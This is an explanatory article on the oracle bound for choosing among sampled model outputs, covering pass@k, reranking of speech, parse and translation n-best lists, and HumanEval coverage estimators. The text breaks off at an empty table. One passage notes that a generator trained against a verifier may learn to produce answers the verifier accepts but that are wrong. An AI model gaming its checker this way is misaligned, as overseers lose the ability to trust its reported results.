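# How much a learned verifier can gain by choosing among sampled AI outputs: the oracle bound and what falls short of it

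## What the oracle bound is and when it holds

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question therefore often give different answers, and one may be right and the other wrong. Drawing several answers and keeping the best could improve results without changing the model, but it is difficult to know which answer is best.

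The generator is the model that produces the answers, and the candidate list is the N answers it produces for one prompt. A selector is any rule that picks one answer from the list, such as a random pick or a majority vote, which returns the most frequent final answer. Other selectors use a verifier, a program or trained model that judges whether an answer is correct. Examples include unit tests that run a piece of code and a second language model instructed to grade answers. A reward model is a trained model that gives an answer a numerical quality score, usually learned from human preferences. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, treat all of these as functions that take a question and a response and return a number. Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest number. A survey, *Enhancing Large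 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), calls it the most common way of selecting with a model.

A verifier's score estimates the true grade, which is the score an answer deserves under the standard one cares about. For a mathematics problem, the true grade is 1 or 0; for a chat answer, it might be the average rating from a panel of careful readers. Two rates describe how far a yes-or-no verifier departs from the true grade. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the true positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts.

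A selector with access to the true grades would pick the best answer on every list. This is called oracle selection. The oracle bound is the average, over prompts, of the best true grade on each list.

### The proof, and the case of right-or-wrong answers

Call the prompt x, the candidates y₁ to y_N, and the true grade of an answer g(x, y). Whatever answer ŷ a selector returns, ŷ is one of the candidates, so

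g(x, ŷ) ≤ max over i of g(x, yᵢ).

Averaging both sides over prompts and sampling randomness gives the selector's average grade on the left and the oracle bound on the right, which completes the proof. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) gives this proof for right-or-wrong answers and points out that it requires no independence assumption. The inequality holds even if the candidates are near-copies of each other or come from five different models. It also holds for every selector, however large or well trained. A better selector can get closer to the bound, but only changing the candidates can raise it.

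When answers are simply right or wrong, the best grade on a list is 1 if the list contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle bound then equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which the literature writes as pass@k. If each draw is independent and succeeds with chance p, all N draws fail with chance (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one success is

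1 − (1 − p)^N.

This formula assumes that the samples are independent, though the bound holds without that assumption. For a set of problems, one applies the formula to each problem with its own p and averages the results.

Headroom is the oracle bound minus a baseline score, which is the score of either a single answer or the generator's own first choice. The share of headroom recovered is the selector's gain over the baseline divided by the headroom. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) calls this share the recovery rate and uses a random pick from the list as the baseline. A random pick scores the same on average as a single sample if all candidates come from one generator under the same settings. In the paper's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Oracle selection gets 0.90 and a random pick averages about 0.74,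 so the headroom is about 0.16. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and on average recovers none of the headroom. A selector that systematically prefers worse answers has a negative share. Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead report the shortfall, coverage minus the selector's success rate, which they call the generation-verification gap.

### Three programming problems

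*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, to measure OpenAI's code model Codex. The paper shows three of the problems, each with the probability that a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes the tests: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following coverage for longer lists of samples.

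| Problem | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every element of a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode a string whose characters another function has cycled in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Relative to a single sample, the headroom is 0.27 with ten samples and 0.44 with a hundred. Most of the gain at ten samples comes from the middle problem, because the easy problem had little left to gain and the hard one has barely improved. Between ten and a hundred samples, most of the increase comes from the hard problem.

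A selector that scores 0.50 on these problems has recovered about 52% of the headroom if it chose from lists of ten, but about 32% if it chose from lists of a hundred, so a share of headroom means little unless N is reported with it.

The formula has to be applied to each problem's success chance before averaging, which gives 0.63 for ten samples and 0.80 for a hundred. Averaging the three chances first and putting the result, 0.358, into the formula gives 0.988 for ten samples and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. These values are too high because averaging first treats the set as three copies of one moderately hard problem, and a generator that succeeds about a third of the time on every problem will soon solve them all. Averaging first never gives too low a value. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p grows, so the average of its values cannot exceed its value at the average p.

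*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point more starkly with two hypothetical models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 0.5 with one sample, but with ten samples A's coverage is 0.999 and B's is still 0.5, so no selector could improve on B's single answers. Calculating the headroom therefore requires the success probability for each problem, not just the benchmark's overall accuracy, and estimating those probabilities from a limited number of samples introduces its own bias.

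### What the bound takes for granted

The bound applies to particular lists, so the selector and the oracle must be compared on the same generator, the same N and the same sampling settings. The setting that matters most often is temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. Chen and colleagues found that for a 679-million-parameter model the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample but 0.8 for coverage at a hundred samples, because varied lists are more likely to contain a right answer. An oracle score measured at one temperature therefore does not bound a selector that works at another. Similarly, a selector with a hundred candidates can beat an oracle with ten without violating the bound, as it would in the example above with any score between 0.63 and 0.80.

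The proof also requires that the selector return one complete answer from the list, unchanged, so the bound doesn't cover a verifier that steps in while the generator is still writing. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyse a generator that writes D random binary digits when the only acceptable output is D zeros. If the verifier checks only finished strings, the generator needs an average of 2^D strings to produce a correct one. It needs an average of only 2D single-digit draws if a perfect verifier checks each digit as it appears and has the generator redraw the bad ones. For D = 20, that is about a million complete strings compared with forty single-digit draws. With a list of ten complete strings, the oracle bound on the chance of success would be about one in a hundred thousand, whereas the step-by-step verifier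 succeeds every time.

Real verifiers are imperfect, and their gains in practice are much smaller. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports success rates for agents, models that work through a task by taking actions, when a verifier picks among several sampled actions at each step. With one sampled action per step, the success rate was 48.7% on TauBench and 49.8% on Terminal-Bench. With nine, it was 55.7% and 54.3%, respectively. These results are evidence that the verifier's guidance helps, but they don't show that the agents exceed the oracle bound for nine complete attempts, which could well be higher on both benchmarks.

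A verifier can also return its criticisms to the generator, which then writes new candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa tested this on 1,055 LiveCodeBench programming problems with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, starting with five candidates per problem. On 117 problems all five of Gemma's candidates were wrong, so no selector could have succeeded, but repair solved 18 of them. For Qwen, repair solved 7 of 215 such problems. Correction can therefore get past the oracle bound on individual problems, but it did not raise total accuracy above the bound, because the system also failed on some problems where the initial candidates included a right answer (18 for Gemma and 8 for Qwen). Gemma's final accuracy was 88.91%, exactly the oracle accuracy of its initial candidates.

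Merging candidates breaks the same condition, because the merged answer may not be on the list. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model either to adopt a correct candidate or to combine partial ideas into a new solution. When such a model gets a problem right although every candidate was wrong, it may have succeeded by combining ideas or simply by having one more try at the problem. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated the two explanations by giving a 4-billion-parameter model the same competition problems with and without four candidates to read. The model's accuracy was 15.5% when it read four wrong candidates and 27.7% when it read none. The experiment covers only sixty problems and one small model that was not trained to merge, so a trained merger might do better. But it shows that solving problems where the oracle scores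 zero is weak evidence that combining helped, and that a fair comparison for a merger is a list that includes an extra fresh attempt.

The oracle bound still holds for a selector that can decline to answer, as long as each refusal counts as zero. If the average excludes refusals, the bound no longer holds. In the HumanEval example with ten samples, an oracle that refuses the third problem scores 0.92 on the other two, well above the bound of 0.63.

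Training against a verifier changes the generator, so the oracle bound from before training doesn't describe the trained model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures the change as the trained model's coverage at 256 samples minus the base model's, a difference that can be positive or negative. The trained model may also have learned to produce answers that the verifier accepts but that are wrong by the true grade.

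The remaining condition is that the grades used to compute the bound are correct. In practice a program assigns them, often by running unit tests or matching a reference answer, and that program can be wrong. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out, unit tests with limited coverage accept some incorrect code. If the grader's only mistake is to accept wrong answers, the oracle figure is too high but still a valid upper bound. A grader that rejects right answers can make the figure too low, so a selector's real performance may exceed its supposed maximum.

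### Why a valid bound can still be a poor forecast

Coverage depends only on whether a right answer is among the candidate answers, not on how easy it is to recognise. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, took the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and offered the same list for every test problem. The list contained the right answer for 73% of the problems. This oracle bound of 73% is valid, but a selector would have to solve the problems itself to reach it, because the list carries no information about them.

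For comparison, a thousand samples from Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, covered 97% of the same problems, and ten samples plus 990 stock guesses covered 91%. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct final answers from the much weaker Pythia-12B and found incorrect reasoning in nine. Dragoi and colleagues saw coverage reach 100% after 2^13 samples per problem on a set of probability problems with only thirty possible answers. Blind guessing among thirty values would reach 97% coverage in a hundred draws, with a single-sample accuracy of about 3%. These tasks have short answers that can be enumerated. A working fifty-line program is much harder to produce by luck, so coverage is better evidence of ability on tasks like that.

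Even a right answer that is there for good reasons may be badly outnumbered. On the hardest of the three HumanEval problems, most of the hundred-sample lists that contain a right answer contain exactly one, alongside 99 wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N with one distribution of reward scores for right answers and another for wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring right answer scores higher than the top-scoring wrong answer. If a reward model scores the one right answer above 99% of wrong answers, and the wrong answers' scores are independent, the chance that the right answer outscores all 99 wrong ones in the list is 0.99^99, or about 37%. More samples bring more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so choosing from more samples by an imperfect score can lower the true grade, an effect known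 as overoptimization. The oracle bound still rises or stays level as the list grows.

A majority vote stops improving for a related reason. With enough samples, it settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyses sampling logs in which coverage rises to 1.00 while the vote's accuracy levels off at 0.87.

A verifier's overall correlation with reference grades, the usual check, also does not determine how much headroom it will recover. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference grades at 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable, but choosing by them recovered only 21.0% of the headroom. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because the scores and the grades tended to be low on the same prompts. That does not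 help in choosing among replies to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27 and two thirds of the comparisons were ties. When the same judge compared replies two at a time instead of scoring them separately, recovery on a set of matched pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although the set included some pairs with an obviously bad reply, which inflates both figures.

The way a verifier is questioned can matter a good deal, and the generator matters too. Tomihari and Ichikawa's results for selection without repair, on the LiveCodeBench lists described above, work out at about 77% of the headroom for Gemma and 32% for Qwen under the same selection method. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the gap between its reward model and an oracle over eight candidates as room for improvement in scoring and selection. This is correct as an upper limit. How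 much of the gap a better verifier could close depends on how many of the oracle's successes were lucky guesses, and on whether the right answers look any different from the wrong ones beside them.

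## Reranking transcripts, parses and translations: where the bound came from

Researchers compared selectors with an oracle long before anyone sampled answers from a large language model. Speech recognisers, parsers and translation systems of the 1990s and 2000s could return an n-best list, the n outputs that the system's own model scored highest. A second model, the reranker, then chose one of them.

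The main reason for the second stage was computing time. A speech recogniser searches a vast number of possible word sequences, so it needs a language model that runs quickly, such as a table of how often one word follows another. In the system described in *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists* (Rayner, Carter and colleagues, 1994), linguistic analysis took 2.1 seconds per transcript on average, which was practical for ten transcripts but not for every sequence in the search. Reranking was also easier to program. Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004) chose it in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* because developing a search algorithm that handles dependencies between distant words would have been a research project in itself.

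The oracle bound also holds for an n-best list, which comes from a search for the top-scoring outputs rather than from random draws. The usual baseline is the first item on the list.

### Ten transcripts of each spoken query

Rayner and colleagues kept the recogniser's ten best transcripts of each of 1,001 spoken queries about air travel. Their reranker computed a weighted sum of the recogniser's own score, a score for whether a grammar could analyse the transcript, and scores from statistics on the words and constructions that tend to occur in right and wrong transcripts.

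To collect these statistics, they compared pairs of transcripts of the same utterance, exactly one of which was correct. The recogniser often turned "a list of" into "a list the", for instance. If a phrase occurs only in the correct transcript in g pairs and only in the wrong one in b pairs, and g is larger than b, its score is

log₂((g + b + 2) / (2(b + 1))).

This gives about 1.6 when g = 9 and b = 1, and about −1.6 when the two counts are swapped. More than 80% of the scores were negative, so the reranker was largely a list of one recogniser's typical mistakes.

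The recogniser's first choice contained an error in 33.7% of utterances. Reranking reduced this to 29.9%, and the oracle reduced it to 15.8%. The reranker therefore achieved 3.8 of a possible 17.9 points of improvement, or about 21%. The word error rate was 7.4% for the first choice, 6.4% after reranking and 3.0% for the oracle, which gives a similar share of 23%.

These figures count a transcript as wrong if it differs from the reference at all. The reranker often picked harmless variants, such as "all of the" for "all the", because its grammatical analysis treated them as equivalent. When Rayner and colleagues accepted such variants, the error rates became 28.8% for the first choice, 22.8% after reranking and 14.0% for the oracle, and the reranker's share of the oracle's improvement rose to about 40%. The change in grading alone almost doubled that share, since the reranker and the lists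 stayed the same.

They also examined the 88 utterances for which the list held an acceptable transcript but the reranker chose an unacceptable one. Half of these failures came from gaps in the grammar. In 21 cases the information needed for the right choice seemed to be present but unused, and 9 cases were unclear. The other 14 offered no apparent reason to prefer the right transcript without hearing the intonation or knowing the rest of the conversation, as when the alternatives were "Minneapolis" and "Indianapolis". The headroom on this measure is about 148 utterances, so with those 14 out of reach, this kind of reranker could in practice recover at most about 90% of it. Rayner and colleagues thought that fixing the other problems could bring recovery to between 70% and 90%.

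An earlier version of the experiment gave better results, but the same speakers appeared in its training and test data. The word-sequence statistics seemed to matter most in that version, but once the speakers were separated, nearly all of the gain came from the linguistic analysis. A learned selector can look better than it is if its training data includes speakers or problems from the test.

### Twenty and fifty parses of each sentence

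A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that groups its words into phrases. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that also appear in a human annotator's tree, and recall is the share of the annotator's phrases that the parser found. *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models* (Ratnaparkhi, 1997) reported about 87% precision and 86% recall on 2,416 Wall Street Journal sentences, the best published result at the time.

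The parser could also return its twenty best trees. Ratnaparkhi called oracle selection among them a "perfect" reranking scheme and treated its score as an upper bound for any real one. The bound was about 93% for both precision and recall. Oracle selection would also raise the share of sentences with an exactly correct tree from 30% to about 53%. Ratnaparkhi didn't include a reranker in the paper, but used the bound to argue for building one, writing that reranking "could yield vastly better accuracy results".

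Eight years later, Charniak and Johnson (*Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, 2005) tested a reranker on the same section of the newspaper corpus, with a stronger parser and lists of up to fifty trees. Their reranker used more than 1.1 million features, most of them counts of particular configurations, such as a phrase headed by "eat" with a complement headed by "pizza". The annotator's exact tree was often missing from the list, so they trained the reranker to pick the best tree on it.

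The results are in f-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The parser's first choice scored 89.7, the reranker 91.0 and the oracle 96.8. Reranking helped, as Ratnaparkhi had expected, but it recovered only about 18% of the headroom between the first choice and the oracle. It removed about 13% of the parser's error, while a perfect choice would have removed 69%.

Charniak and Johnson also report oracle scores of 91.4 for lists of two trees, 94.8 for ten and 96.0 for twenty-five. A perfect choice between the top two trees would thus have beaten the learned choice among fifty. Most of the possible gain was available near the top of the list, and list length was not the reranker's main limitation.

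It is hard to know how much of the remaining gap a better reranker could have closed, because human annotators disagree about some trees. Charniak and Johnson knew of no accepted figure for annotator agreement, but suggested 97% as a reasonable guess at the highest accuracy anyone could reach on this corpus. The oracle's score of 96.8 is close to that, and some of its choices probably follow decisions that another careful annotator would have made differently. No reranker could predict those decisions from the sentence. This problem is much more serious in translation, where one sentence can have many good versions.

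### A thousand translations and four references

The usual automatic metric for translation in the 2000s was BLEU, which measures word overlap with one or more human reference translations. For each sequence length, typically one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference. It then combines these shares and lowers the score if the output is too short.

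*Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004), the long report on the same project, lists "he is fully able to activate team" as a system error. The correct version has "the" before "team". All seven words of the system's output match it, as do five of the six word pairs, four of the five triples and three of the four four-word sequences. A good translation in different words, such as "he can easily get the team going", would score far lower against that reference. Using several references reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also raises all scores, because there are more sequences to match.

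Och and colleagues had 878 Chinese test sentences, each with four English reference translations. Their system produced up to 16,384 candidate translations of each sentence. They wanted to know how good these lists were before working on a reranker, so they calculated the oracle in two ways.

The direct method selects the candidates that give the highest BLEU score against the references and reports that score. BLEU is computed over a whole set of sentences, so finding the best combination of candidates requires a search, which may have stopped slightly short of the true maximum. The second method selects candidates by their match with one reference and scores the selection against the other three, then repeats this with each reference in turn and averages the four results. The table gives both oracle scores on the three-reference scale.

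| Candidates per sentence | Same references for selecting and scoring | Held-out references for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

Human translations score 35.8 on this scale. With 1,024 candidates, the same-reference oracle scores well above that, although the candidates came from a system that regularly dropped verbs and scrambled word order. Those lists are unlikely to contain better translations than professionals write. Och and colleagues compare the procedure to asking people for a new translation while showing them the references. With held-out references, the oracle scores only 31.7, and the headroom shrinks from 11.7 points to 3.4.

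When an oracle selects candidates using the same references that score them, part of its gain is luck, and that part grows with the length of the list. Suppose that all the candidates for a sentence are equally good, and that their scores differ only because some happen to share more wording with the references. If these differences are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of four candidates scores about 1.0 s above the average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2 s. Against new references with unrelated wording, the expected gain is zero for any length of list. This simple model exaggerates the effect, because real candidates do differ in quality and many are near-copies of each other, but it explains why the gap between the two columns widens as the lists grow.

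The held-out figure isn't strictly a bound, because it comes from a selector that knows one reference translation and judges candidates by word overlap with it. A bilingual reader who understood the Chinese might choose better and score above 31.7. Och and colleagues note that selecting with more references would presumably give a better oracle, so their estimate is probably a little pessimistic. The same-reference figure of 40.0 is a valid bound on the BLEU score with those references, but a poor guide to how much the translations could improve. The best score a selector could achieve without knowing the scoring references probably lies between the two figures, closer to the held-out one.

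The actual reranker's final score used all four references, so it isn't comparable with the held-out oracle's 31.7, which used a different set. With all four references, the baseline is 31.6 rather than 28.3, and reranking the top 1,000 candidates with the best combination of features raised it to 32.9. That this is higher than 31.7 doesn't show that the reranker beat the oracle.

On the four-reference scale, the same-reference oracle with 1,024 candidates scores 45.3, and the reranker recovered about 10% of the headroom between the baseline of 31.6 and that score. Selecting with all four references leaves none to hold out, so Och and colleagues converted the three-reference result. The held-out oracle had improved on the baseline there by a factor of about 1.13, and multiplying 31.6 by 1.13 gives 35.7, which they call a more realistic upper limit. The reranker recovered about 32% of the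 headroom up to 35.7. The abstract of the longer report gives the final score as 33.2, which would make the shares about 12% and 39%. With either final score, the reranker's share of the headroom is more than three times as large when the limit is 35.7 instead of 45.3.

The project aimed to use grammatical analysis to remove obvious errors, but no single grammatical feature produced a statistically significant improvement. The best feature, a simple model of which English words tend to accompany which Chinese words, reached 32.5 without using any grammar.

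This is partly because the grammatical signals were poor guides to quality. The parser gave the machine's output higher probabilities than the professional translations. The average log-probability was −147.2 for the system's first choices, −148.5 for the oracle's choices and −154.9 for the human references, so reranking by this score would have favored worse translations. Och and colleagues attributed the machine output's higher scores to its vocabulary, which had fewer unseen words and more common ones.

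### Speech and translation systems of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report oracle error rates, now for neural networks that make far fewer errors than earlier systems. Chance matches with the reference are a smaller concern in speech recognition, where there is usually one correct transcript. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, drew 64 transcripts per recording from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The standard single transcript had a word error rate of 4.2%, and the oracle's was 1.3%.

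Minimum Bayes risk decoding did best in that comparison. It returns the candidate that is most similar on average to all the others, which works like a majority vote for outputs that are rarely identical, and it needs no training. Its error rate was 3.3%, which recovered about 31% of the headroom. NoRefER, a language model trained to rank transcripts without hearing the audio, had an error rate of 7.3%, much worse than no reranking. ProGRes, which combines the recogniser's score with a language model's, reached 4.3%, although Jinnai had to run it with a weaker language model than its developers recommend. On noisy Japanese recordings, minimum Bayes risk decoding recovered only about 9% of the headroom, and NoRefER and ProGRes again did worse than no reranking.

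Jinnai measured similarity between candidates with BLEU but scored the result by word error, because a selector tends to get an inflated score on the measure it selects by. BLEU worked poorly on very short utterances. "Yeah" and "yes" have no words in common, so BLEU scores them as no more alike than two unrelated words, and on noisy recordings of meetings the consensus choice raised word error from 38.0% to 56.8%.

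Agreement among candidates doesn't show that they make sense as English. In a preprint, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) tested whether outside knowledge of language helps. The test used a small recogniser, with 22 million parameters, on the harder recordings in LibriSpeech. The recogniser's ordinary output had a word error rate of 6.02%, while the oracle reached 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128. Eleven methods chose among 16 candidates using the recogniser's own scores and internal signals, sometimes combined with simple outside statistics, and none gave a significant improvement.

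Novosad then gave more weight in the consensus to candidates that RoBERTa, a language model trained on text, scored as more plausible. This reduced word error to 5.79% with 16 candidates and 5.53% with 128, closing 15% and 20% of the headroom. With the same settings, error on separate recordings fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. As the lists grew from 4 to 128 candidates, the correlation between the recogniser's scores and the actual errors fell in size from 0.57 to 0.27, while RoBERTa's fell only from 0.58 to 0.46. The gain depended on the lists containing candidates better than the ordinary output. On recordings from the European Parliament, 91.5% of utterances had no such candidate, and the method brought no significant improvement.

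These shares are close to the 23% of word errors that Rayner and colleagues recovered with ten candidates in 1994. Reranking may still have improved since then, because recognisers now get most of the easy cases right on their own, so the choices that remain for the selector are harder.

*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered in the 2026 evaluation campaign of IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation. The system had to transcribe, translate and summarise talks, and answer questions about them. It generated 17 candidates per input: its ordinary output, one produced from audio cut into short segments, and fifteen random samples. The reranker received the audio, the instruction and the candidates, but no task label, so a single method had to work for all four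 tasks.

The table shows the oracle and the share of headroom that three methods recovered. "Likelihood" picks the candidate to which a speech-and-text model assigns the highest probability given the audio, and "consensus" is minimum Bayes risk decoding. "Combined" uses both, and the model compares the two picks if they differ. Transcription is scored by word error rate, where lower is better. The other tasks use learned metrics that compare outputs with references, where higher is better.

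| Task | Ordinary output | Oracle | Likelihood | Consensus | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 40.8 | 8.7 | 78% | −10% | 60% |
| Question answering | 37.2 | 51.7 | −77% | 2% | −23% |
| Summarisation | 29.4 | 33.2 | −223% | −21% | −57% |
| Translation | 75.3 | 81.4 | 15% | 4% | 18% |

The paper's discussion puts the translation headroom at 2.0 points, but its overall and language-by-language results both give about 6.1, which the table follows.

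Selecting by likelihood achieved most of the large possible gain in transcription but made answers and summaries much worse. Much of the harm came from the candidate made from segmented audio, which likelihood selected for 23% of the questions and 35% of the summaries. Segmenting a long talk helps a system transcribe every word but ruins an answer that depends on the whole talk. Selecting by consensus never picked that candidate, so it avoided the harm to answers but missed the gain in transcription. Asking the model to compare candidates in pairs didn't work well either. In a knockout sequence that started with the ordinary output, the model strongly favoured whichever candidate came first. Comparing every pair almost removed this bias, but the results were still worse than the ordinary output on three of the four tasks.

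Much of the headroom here may have been easy to capture without reranking. In a separate test of the system, segmenting the audio every time cut word error in transcription from 37.7% to 11.7% and raised the translation score from 73.9 to 80.6. A rule that used segmented audio for those two tasks and the ordinary output for the rest would probably have beaten every reranker in the table, but it requires knowing the task. For answers and summaries, by contrast, many wordings are acceptable, so an oracle that selects by similarity to the scoring references can owe part of its lead to phrasing that happens to match them, as it did in the Chinese translations. Ugan and colleagues used the combined method only for English and Chinese in their final entry, because reranking had made the German and Italian results worse.

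## HumanEval: estimating the bound from a limited number of samples

Programs are easier to grade than translations because a computer can run them. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains 164 problems. Each has the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, Codex, on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which contains solutions to many existing exercises. They also found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores against the reference solution than right ones did.

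### Codex and its own probabilities

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, while GPT-3, the general language model it was developed from, solved none. Codex-S, a version with further training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, which is the oracle accuracy with 100 samples.

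An autocomplete tool should show one suggestion instead of a hundred, but it can't use that oracle to choose one because it has no tests for the function a user is about to write. Chen and colleagues therefore tried choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires only the generator's own token probabilities. This solved 44.5% of the problems. Choosing by the sum instead of the average could be slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs.

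The selector gained 6.8 of a possible 39.8 points over the single-sample score of 37.7%, or about 17%. The paper also reports 32.2% for a single Codex-S sample at temperature 0.8, the temperature used for the hundred-sample lists. The 37.7% probably comes from a lower temperature, which suits single answers better, although a figure caption gives 0.8 for everything. Compared with a random pick from the same lists, the selector gained 12.3 of a possible 45.3 points, or about 27%. The 17% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to draw a hundred samples, while the 27% figure describes how well the selector chooses.

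Average log-probability became a common way to rank programs. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) instead proposed a consensus method that ranks programs by how many tokens each shares with the others. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model, Codex-D, to write descriptions of programs, then chose the program from which Codex-D was most likely to produce the original description. This beat choosing at random but did worse than average log-probability.

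Selecting with a few tests helped far more on APPS, a larger collection of programming problems in which each description includes three examples of inputs and correct outputs. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex and chose among those that reproduced the three examples. On introductory problems, accuracy rose from 4.1% for a single sample to 22.8%. The oracle accuracy was 25.0%, so this selector recovered about 89% of the headroom. On the harder interview problems it recovered about 70%, though the oracle reached only 3.7%. The comparison with HumanEval isn't controlled, but running a program on three examples gives information that the generator's confidence doesn't.

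### Coverage from 200 samples

The simplest way to estimate coverage at 100 samples is to draw 100 for each problem and check whether any is right. This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them in the estimate.

Suppose that c of a problem's n samples are right, and that someone picks k of the n at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that n items contain. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) consist only of wrong answers. The share of groups with at least one right answer is therefore

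1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and this share is the estimate of coverage at k. With four samples, one of them right, three of the six possible pairs include the right one, so the estimate for lists of two is 0.5.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true coverage. Any group of k samples consists of k independent draws from the generator, so it includes a right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample is right. The estimate is the fraction of all such groups that include a right answer, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap heavily, but this affects only how noisy the estimate is.

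The plug-in estimate, which substitutes c/n for p in the formula for coverage to give 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average. It equals the chance of finding a right answer in k draws from the pool with replacement, where some draws may repeat earlier ones. If one of 200 samples is right, a random group of 100 different samples includes it half the time, so the unbiased estimate is 0.50. The plug-in estimate is only 0.39, because 100 draws with replacement can miss the right sample by repeating others.

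The flattening of the coverage curve causes both this bias and the error from averaging success chances across problems, but the two go in opposite directions. Overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so random errors in c/n make the result too low on average.

The string-decoding problem in HumanEval shows how large the bias can be. A single Codex sample solves it with probability 0.005, so its true coverage at 100 samples is 0.394. The table lists the possible outcomes of drawing 200 samples and the estimates each one gives.

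| Right samples out of 200 | Chance of this outcome | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.367 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.751 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.877 | 0.779 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | about 0.95 | about 0.88 |
| Average over outcomes | | 0.394 | 0.326 |

With exactly one right sample, the plug-in estimate happens to equal the true value and the unbiased estimate is too high. But about equally often no sample is right and both estimates are 0. The unbiased estimate is higher in the other cases by just enough to make its average correct. It is still very noisy for a single problem, so it is only useful as an average over many problems.

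The plug-in estimator's bias also shrinks as n grows, so a team could report a better score for the same model by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

The HumanEval paper's program avoids calculating binomial coefficients directly because they can be very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. The program instead computes the ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) by multiplying the factors 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n. The method requires k to be no larger than n, so coverage for more than n samples has to be extrapolated.

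### One pool of answers for every selector

The same reasoning works for any selector that gives each answer a score. Sort the n answers from the lowest score to the highest, and suppose there are no ties. The i-th answer wins in a random group of k if the group includes it and takes its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 answers below it. The chance of this is

wᵢ = C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

The sum of each answer's true grade times its wᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the selector's score with lists of k answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, credit this estimator to 2021 and 2023 papers on reward models.

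Sorting by the true grade instead gives the oracle bound. The c right answers then take the top c places, so a group has a wrong winner only when all its members are wrong, and the weights of the right answers add up to the coverage estimate above. Ties in the true grade don't affect the bound, because tied answers contribute the same amount whichever wins.

Suppose a generator gives five answers to one question and a verifier ranks them. From lowest-ranked to highest, the answers are wrong, right, wrong, right and wrong.

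| List length k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
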